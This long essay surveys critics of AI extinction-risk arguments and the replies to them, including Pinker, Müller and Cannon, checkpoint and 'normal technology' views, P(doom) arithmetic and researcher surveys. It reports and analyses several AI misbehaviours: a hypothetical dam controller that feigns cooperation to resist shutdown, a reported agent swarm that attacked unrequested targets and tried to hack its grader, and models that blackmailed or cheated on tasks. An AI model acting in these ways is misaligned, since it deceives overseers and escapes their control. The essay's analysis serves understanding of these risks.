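Readers raised this objection in 2022 in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. One admirer of Pinker's books was saddened that he had debated AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another thought he might not have read about it, but a third remembered Stuart Russell explaining something like it to Pinker on a podcast. One commenter who partly sided with Pinker asked whether the concept was central to AI or only to the online community that worried about it.

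Pinker comes closest to an answer in his reply to the stories about literal-minded machines. He says that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as calling a system that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else "artificially stupid". On this view, the machine at the dam would know that its operators wanted to be able to replace it, and would take that into account.

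Pinker was largely right that AI would understand what people want. Older stories about AI often featured a machine that misread a simple request, and current language models seldom make such crude mistakes. But a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a confidence trickster may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do. Pinker draws the same distinction when he argues that intelligence brings no desire for power. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, then so is concern for human beings, and an intelligent machine might lack that concern as well as the desire for power.

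His two replies are hard to reconcile. He answers the conquering robot by treating intelligence as a neutral ability that can serve any goal, but in answering the paperclip machine he assumes that intelligence includes a readiness to respect goals other than the one it is pursuing. He could avoid the conflict by saying that developers will in practice train machines to care about what people mean, and check that they do. That position is sensible, but it is a prediction about how well alignment and testing will work, which is what advocates doubt, and the definition of intelligence does not support it.

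Pinker relies on testing. He cites Russell's remark that civil engineers don't treat keeping a bridge up as a separate subject from building one. Pinker takes this to show that safe AI is simply AI. But Russell is one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, and his remark works better as a standard for AI researchers to meet than as evidence that they are meeting it.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

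The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have accused advocates of a similar inconsistency. Müller had earlier surveyed expert forecasts with Bostrom. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), he and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument from two premises.

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

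Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence like that of people, who can think about their goals as well as how to reach them. A person playing Go can notice that the building is on fire and decide that winning no longer matters. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A Go program has this kind of intelligence and would keep playing despite the fire. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premises, and if "intelligence" is given the same meaning in both, Müller and Cannon think at least one of them is false.

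This objection is much more exact than Pinker's, and it identifies something that advocates often leave vague. The best reply is that a machine could be general in what it reasons about and still be instrumental in how it decides, choosing actions by how well they serve the goal it already has. It might understand law, biology, office politics and even debates about what goals are worth having, and it might predict that its operators would like to change its own goal. Such a machine could notice the fire, and would leave the building if burning would stop it from winning later games.

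Müller and Cannon can answer that a machine able to think about everything would also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Perhaps it would, but it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and if the goal itself is the only standard it cares about, it will probably keep pursuing it. People who reflect on their love for their children don't usually conclude that they should stop loving them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether reasoning alone can lead any mind, whatever it starts out wanting, to care about what is right, which is an old question in moral philosophy. Someone who thinks it can has grounds to accept the objection. Advocates mostly do not think so, and even someone who did might not want to rely on every machine reasoning well enough.

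The objection also applies best to versions of the argument that depend on superintelligence. Instrumental intelligence might supply all the abilities that Carlsmith's version requires. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that the damage would be due to superintelligence.

### How likely the whole story is

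On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, writing that he had had enough of hearing people like him called paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates with an audience vote reward put-downs. He apologised for any offence he had given but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios were preposterous. Alexander answered Pinker's arguments on 6 October and said he found Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

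Pinker (2026) published his long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It begins with the gloomier ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories, finds people in the way, and kills them with biological weapons and drones in mid-2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also teases *AI 2027* for choosing 2027 as the most likely year, which was then six weeks off. But *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the killing in the passage Pinker quotes comes three years later.

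His main objection is that too many things would have to go wrong. 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the essay, gives six conditions.

1. Somebody builds a superhuman AI that can invent weapons such as timed, airborne nanobacteria.
2. It forms the goal, or a subsidiary goal, of killing everyone.
3. It hides this from its engineers and escapes their control.
4. It acquires the physical means to kill more than eight billion people.
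5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, defensive AI and everybody who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in an unpredictable world.

For all six together to have a 30 per cent chance, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the combined probability would be under 2 per cent.

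This is a legitimate way to reason, and Carlsmith uses it too. It makes people who quote a high number say which steps they think are nearly certain. But they have to estimate each probability as if the earlier steps had already happened, which can make the later ones much higher than they would be on their own. For example, a machine that could invent undetectable weapons and fool its makers would be better than most opponents at acquiring the means to kill people. The last condition also largely repeats the two before it. If the first two conditions each had a probability of 60 per cent and the other four 90 per cent, the combined probability would be about 24 per cent, which is inside Alexander's range.

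The list also describes one kind of plot in unusual detail, while Alexander's estimate covers every way AI might cause extinction, including ways that don't need nanobacteria or a perfect plan. Ten independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 26 per cent. Real routes are not independent, since nearly all of them start with a very capable and badly misaligned machine, so the combined chance would be lower. Still, showing that one story is improbable doesn't show that extinction is improbable. An AI that left a few survivors in submarines would also have caused an existential catastrophe.

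None of this makes Alexander's number reliable. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", which is a reasonable description of a figure that nobody can check against past cases. The description also applies to very low estimates, such as the total from the calculation with six conditions, which depends on its author's subjective judgment of each condition.

### What Pinker now grants

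Pinker's views on the dangers of AI have changed more than his views on superintelligence. In 2018 the only challenge from AI he discussed as real was job loss, which he called mundane and expected to be slow. He mocked the idea that teenagers might brew a genocidal virus in their bedrooms. In 2019 he wrote that he was not worried about advances in AI, and that panic about home-made bioweapons had only encouraged governments to spy on people.

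The summary at the top of his September 2026 letter says that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". According to 网易, he thinks talk of extinction distracts people from practical risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents out of control. Including out-of-control agents is a large concession, because someone who accepts that an agent can get out of control already accepts a mild form of what advocates fear, and disagrees with them about how far it could go. Robbins reports that both men want regulation and neither wants a ban on AI now, and that Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for harm.

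Pinker's central argument has hardly changed. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced Pinker's 27 November podcast appearance by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power and what "superintelligence" means. Pinker had answered both questions by 2018. Since then, he has mainly added an attack on numerical estimates of extinction risk.

The two men still disagree about physical power. According to Robbins, Pinker finds it reassuring that AI depends on people for chips and electricity. Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines. In 2018 Pinker wrote that without human cooperation an AGI would be an "impotent brain in a vat". That is true, but companies sell AI to do things, and people will cooperate a great deal with a machine that seems helpful. Whether they would notice a problem and stop cooperating in time depends more on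 institutions than on intelligence.

They also disagree about whether anyone should worry about machines suffering, an idea Pinker calls "depraved". A machine could be dangerous without feeling anything, so this disagreement doesn't affect the risk argument.

Alexander's and Pinker's policies would differ most if AI advanced faster than people's ability to control it. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and thinks that either alignment research will succeed or people will have to permanently ban minds smarter than their own. Pinker doesn't expect people to face that choice, because he doubts that "smarter than our own" describes anything a company could build.

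## The argument that people would notice and stop it

Pinker's remark that an AI without human cooperation would be a brain in a vat is reassuring only if people would withdraw their cooperation in time. Critics who don't share his views on intelligence can still believe that people would. They can grant, at least for the sake of argument, that developers might build a dangerous machine, and reply that people would see the danger and stop it. These critics deny the fourth step of the risk argument, that a misaligned system could succeed.

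### Switching it off, or not building it

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. He suggested that people would notice, and asked, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" Swoboda and colleagues, who quote the remark, add that he seems to have changed his view since.

Two years later, in *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker proposed an even simpler remedy. He wrote that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the way to deal with it is straightforward: "don't build one". MIRI would accept the advice but disagree that it is easy to follow. Developers set out to build a machine that does valuable work, and they may learn that it is dangerous only after they have built it.

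Schmidt's remedy, an off switch, works well for many systems, such as the image generator that Google took offline in 2024. It is a good safeguard when a system is weaker than a superintelligence and runs on a few known computers. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence would be different because it could store copies of itself in many places and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. But they infer these abilities from the definition of superintelligence, so their reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that such a machine is coming.

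### The stages before a catastrophe

Richards and colleagues give a more detailed reason for confidence. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence doesn't decide the outcome. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, for example, probably helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, including many more intelligent than plants. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence that understood this would want to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

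AI would stop depending on people only if machines ran the whole supply chain, including mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Richards and his co-authors expect this to take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. They think each major advance would give people a chance to intervene, as would any plan to put AI in charge of weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from three premises.

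1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe, but they may still fail to. Suppose they have an even chance of stopping a dangerous project at each of five checkpoints. If the chances are independent, the project gets past all five only about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that competition is too fierce for anyone to stop the project at any checkpoint. The project then gets through about 32 per cent of the time, and adding another five checkpoints would lower that only to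 about 30 per cent. Extra checkpoints help much less if people fail at all of them for the same reason.

Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the checkpoints that come after superintelligence because they think a superintelligent machine could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack its way to weapons that nobody had given it. They slightly underestimate how long this would take, since money can't get a chip factory built overnight. Richards and his co-authors are right that a machine that killed the people running its power stations today would soon stop working, but this dependence only gives the machine a reason to wait.

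People may also automate the economy without deciding to. A firm automates a mine to cut its costs, and no one person decides whether the last link in the supply chain should be automated too. Richards and his co-authors recognise that a machine might manipulate people into building things for it, and they recommend teaching people to resist manipulation, as companies already do with phishing. But people don't need to be manipulated into building the data centers AI runs on. "Data centers do not build themselves," they write, yet governments are eager to have them. In September 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary AI safety pact and also backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

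Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, the decision to build, more promising. People would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before building it, and then agree not to build it. Recognising the danger is hard because AI models have acquired abilities their developers did not predict, and researchers' explanations of what happens inside them can be plausible but wrong. Agreement is also hard to reach. None of the leading AI companies joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

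### Carelessness as the real fault

Other critics blame people more than machines. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has attributed AI's risks to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". If the fault lies with reckless developers, gullible users and slow regulators, ordinary good practice might be enough to manage the risks. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty and set out its premises.

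1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as recklessness, poor foresight or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reason to do that even if AI poses no existential risk.
4. If they can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

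The first premise may fail if researchers who don't know of one another each work sensibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. But if every harmful outcome counts as carelessness, the premise is true by definition and uninformative. Developers need to know *which* kinds of carelessness would be disastrous. For instance, to avoid training a system that hides its aims, they have to study how training could produce one, but this kind of research is unnecessary according to the fourth premise.

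Other industries also learned much of their good practice from accidents. Investigators study a plane crash so that the next plane will be safer, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may get only one chance with a superintelligent system. They also note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI scientists, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. That is a reason to doubt that people will judge the risk well.

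Some advocates, too, put a lot of faith in developers being careful. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Even if Amodei is right, the care he describes includes a great deal of safety research and slower development, so his view gives little support to critics who want to do without them.

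### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a much more developed account of why people will stay in control. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

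In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations decide to use the products, and the use spreads as society adapts. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, which the World Bank published, the method is the large language model, the product is an AI code editor, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. Each of these stages has its own speed limits. However fast a medical model improves, a hospital still has to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind what the technology can do. If so, organisations will give AI power slowly enough to notice and correct problems, and an increasing share of human work will be controlling AI.

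Their main evidence comes from the history of earlier technologies, and the economy of early 2026 fitted that pattern well. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the writer Derek Thompson's observations that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Software is a harder test because programmers adopted AI so quickly. In September, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing almost all the code at many companies, but that they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster.

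This evidence is about jobs and growth. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. For misuse, they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their example is software that automatically searches programs for security flaws. It has been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. But defenders could use it too, and had better access to their own systems, so it became a standard tool of defence. They admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

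Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to prevention because they think prevention is brittle. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to strengthen their defences. They concede that governments have so far done an "underwhelming" job of this.

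So they expect society to cope with AI that is already widespread, rather than to notice dangerous AI and stop it. This could plausibly work against criminals who use AI, since there are many defenders and most attacks do limited damage. It is less clear that it would work against a misaligned system more capable than the defenders. The essay largely leaves that case aside because its authors think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea.

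*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is a normal technology. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy because, it argues, slowing down defensive work would be especially dangerous if AI is not normal.

Narayanan has since made the exception more explicit. In July 2026 he told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). He said he was "not particularly losing sleep" over it. Two months later he wrote that a human bottleneck in AI research is essential for staying in control, that people could lose control if AI reached full recursive self-improvement,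 and that this would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

This exception matters because the usual limits on how quickly organisations adopt AI hardly apply inside an AI company. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but the company that made it can immediately use it to help develop the next one. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate suggests that this has begun to have an effect, though people were still involved. Narayanan expects them to remain involved because much research work can't be specified as a task. There is some evidence for this. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They also announced a new research organisation that will, among other things,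 repeat such tests as models improve.

### Why noticing may not lead to stopping

A system that can foresee an attempt to stop it may show no warning signs, even to people who are watching carefully. The imaginary system at the dam, for example, would look cooperative until resistance seemed likely enough to succeed, so its operators could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it would keep cooperating.

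People may already depend on an AI system by the time they notice a problem with it. Slow adoption gives them time before they depend on it, but it also ends with AI built into hospitals, banks and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and nobody could switch either off today without causing a disaster.

Competition can also keep people from stopping. Suppose six companies each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops, the risk falls from 12 per cent to 10, and that company loses its business to the other five. All six might prefer that everyone stopped, yet none would stop alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI company employees who wrote to Washington in July said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together.

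### What people noticed in 2026, and what they stopped

The employees' letter was one of several warnings that year. Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter later had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

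In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within the same period, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

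Richards and his co-authors predicted in 2023 that people would know in advance when the danger was becoming more credible. They were partly right, because many of the people closest to the technology saw warning signs before any catastrophe. But experts disagreed about what the signs meant. Christiano and Narayanan, for example, both knew that AI was speeding up AI research, but only one of them wanted a pause.

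Responses to Amodei's proposal varied. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed it. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason said the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

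The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Officials were considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

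On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that included a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. He still called a complete stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Anthropic had meanwhile begun to slow down by itself. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December.

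| Measure | Status | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve the next | Voluntary | 14 days per model |
| Anthropic postpones the first stage of training its next model | Voluntary | At least six weeks, once |
| Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | None required |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed by six companies | None required |
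| Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal | None |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill before Congress | None |

These delays are short. If a company released a new leading model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 per cent. The effect would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

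Critics can reasonably find 2026 encouraging. Employees and chief executives spoke up before a catastrophe. Within about four months of the July letter, the leading companies had accepted audits, the United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Anthropic had postponed a model. That is quick for most institutions. Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. If he is right, waiting for clearer signs had some advantages.

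Advocates think that people noticed the risk during those same months and mostly carried on. The heads of several leading companies said they wanted to go slower, but no law yet made any of them do so. Kapoor and his co-authors make a different criticism. They think some of the industry's strongest critics rely too heavily on slowing AI down and neglect resilience. But they also call resilience "the most neglected component today", so the defence they recommend was not in place either.

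The year's events are better evidence that people would notice than that they would stop it. They tested only part of the argument, because nobody had to shut down a capable system that was resisting, and four months is very little time to pass a law. Swoboda and colleagues had argued that companies which wouldn't pause in 2023, when AI brought in relatively little money, could not be trusted to act responsibly when the stakes were highest. Anthropic's postponement is slight evidence against that, since the company was reportedly telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A stronger test would be whether it kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it.

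## The argument that there is no evidence

Critics who expect people to notice a dangerous AI and stop it dispute a specific step of the risk argument. Others complain that advocates have given them nothing solid enough to refute. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer sees no reason to expect a superintelligence to take over the world, and he objects that even very restrained publications report credulously on the prospect.

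People who say there is no evidence may mean any of three things.

1. Nobody can test the claims.
2. The probabilities are invented.
3. Earlier predictions of doom failed.

The first and third are hard to combine, because a theory whose predictions failed must have been testable. The second could be true even of a testable claim, if people put a number on it before testing it.

### The case that the theory is untestable

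*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the fullest version of the first complaint. It criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. Erdil is the researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040.

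Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, since even someone who understood natural selection would have found it hard to predict that people would love ice cream.

Barnett and his co-authors begin with the lack of evidence. The book's main chapter on misalignment contains a dialogue between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real AI. An online appendix does list real cases. One model resorted to blackmail, others chose to let a person die in a constructed scenario, another regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that people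 also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. They think such cases are rare and suggest human drives rather than alien ones.

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares don't count AI's good behaviour as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly tone is weak evidence about their goals. Barnett and colleagues say the same argument could be made about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

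They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small adjustments to all the numbers in a network. They think this is more like a child's learning, which is fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

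The last argument is about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because nobody can correct a machine that is already able to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through this range too, where engineers can find and fix its faults. OpenAI made its models more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without finding a general solution to alignment.

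### Replies to the essay

Readers debated Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where advocates are common. One said that the preferences don't have to be alien, because a person with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness might be disastrous too. Another replied that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That is true, but the broader risk argument requires only goals that people did not intend, so showing that every fault on the list is human would not refute it.

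Another reader disputed the point about gradient descent, arguing that although developers can adjust every number in a network, they do it with a simple rule, short enough to fit in DNA, and choose what to reward largely by seeing what works. This is a good reply, because the researchers who trained the coin-collecting agent could also adjust all its numbers, and it still learned the wrong goal. But the commercial success of chatbots suggests that developers can shape behaviour more precisely than evolution could.

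One reader argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about it have to rely on logic. If so, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of how a system would behave later, as with the imaginary dam controller.

Even poor evidence should slightly change how likely we think a theory is. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic theory a 20 per cent chance, and today's models then behave well for a year. If optimists had given such a year a 99 per cent chance and pessimists 90 per cent, the probability of the pessimistic theory should fall only to about 18.5 per cent. If pessimists had given good behaviour just a 30 per cent chance, it should fall to about 7 per cent. In the first case, a year of bad behaviour would have raised it to about 71 per cent. But a pessimist who says that weak models will behave well whatever their goals, and so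 makes the same prediction as optimists, can't treat bad behaviour as confirmation.

Critics' belief that AI will remain correctable once it could overpower people is also untested, and success with GPT-5 doesn't change that. Trial and error works if the faults engineers see in weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, and if the systems don't learn to hide their faults.

One reader also argued that MIRI deserved no credit for predicting that models would cheat, because researchers had noticed the problem before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a team rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it went round in circles. In 2004 another group rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight stretch. The objection weakens MIRI's claim to foresight, but the examples also provide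 some of the evidence that critics say is missing for the second step, that AI may pursue goals nobody intended.

### Where the probabilities come from

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, with a calculation John Graunt made in 1662. Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes, which is why Pinker compares P(doom) estimates to moods.

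Breaking the catastrophe into steps makes advocates' reasoning easier to inspect, but it doesn't solve this problem, because they have to estimate each step too. If an argument has six independent steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all six hold is 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is 26 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 53 per cent.

Critics often use this arithmetic to show that a long argument must be improbable, but it can give the wrong answer if the steps are linked. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will turn out to be far more capable than its overseers. If it does, each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance, and otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step taken alone has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all six is about 27 per cent, rather than the 1.6 per cent we would get by multiplying the six separate chances. Once the first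 step has happened, the second has an 82 per cent chance, because the first is evidence that AI is very capable.

The probability of an outcome is also higher when there is more than one way to reach it. If there is a 40 per cent chance of a capable and badly misaligned system, and such a system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in one particular way, the combined chance is 12 per cent. If the system could cause a catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a 30 per cent chance, the combined chance is 26 per cent.

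Dividing an argument into more steps can lower the final probability. Someone who assigns about 80 per cent to any plausible step will end at 26 per cent with six steps and 7 per cent with twelve, even if both lists describe the same events. The total therefore depends partly on how many steps are listed, and both critics and advocates can choose a number that favours their side.

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows how much depends on these judgements. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises hold, so they can be multiplied together.

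| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can feasibly build AI that is capable enough and makes plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building an aligned system is much harder than building a misaligned one that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some such systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
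| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

Raising both of the 40 per cent figures to 56 would double the total, which is roughly the change Carlsmith made in 2022 when he revised his estimate to above 10 per cent. Lowering every figure in the table by ten percentage points would give a total of 1.6 per cent, and raising every figure by ten, with the last capped at 100, would give about 13. Few people could defend their judgement of such premises to within ten points, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little. But even 1.6 per cent would be a very high chance of losing everyone. To get a negligible total, a critic has to give, and defend, a very low probability for at least one premise.

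### What AI researchers say about extinction

The AI Impacts surveys collect many such guesses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from the 2023 survey about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that, depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave outcomes that bad at least a 10 per cent chance.

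AI Impacts published its 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The first figure may be only a small change, since one wording of the question had already produced 51 per cent in the previous year's survey.

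Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said he had declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" point of view, and some asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't say how it would happen.

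Grace replied that it was important to know whether AI researchers were worried, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts has since given a fuller answer. The team asked half of the respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation before mentioning extinction. It also worded the extinction question in several ways, and the median answer to every version was 5 or 10 per cent.

These checks rule out an effect of one particular wording, but not the effect of raising the subject at all. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided that effect by letting researchers name their greatest worry in their own words, but that question wasn't about likelihood. So neither survey shows what researchers would have said about the probability of extinction if nobody had suggested it to them.

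Selection can have a much larger effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a modified version of the question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI Impacts has evidence that its own result doesn't come from enthusiasts, because the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. This answers the charge of bias but supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents are not analysing the risk carefully.

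AI Impacts defends publishing researchers' guesses on the grounds that people had often assumed nobody working on AI was worried, which the surveys show to be false. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

### Predictions that failed

Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment well before language models. The two did not foresee these models or predict that AI with such a command of language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. This should count against them, but not against advocates who never shared their expectations.

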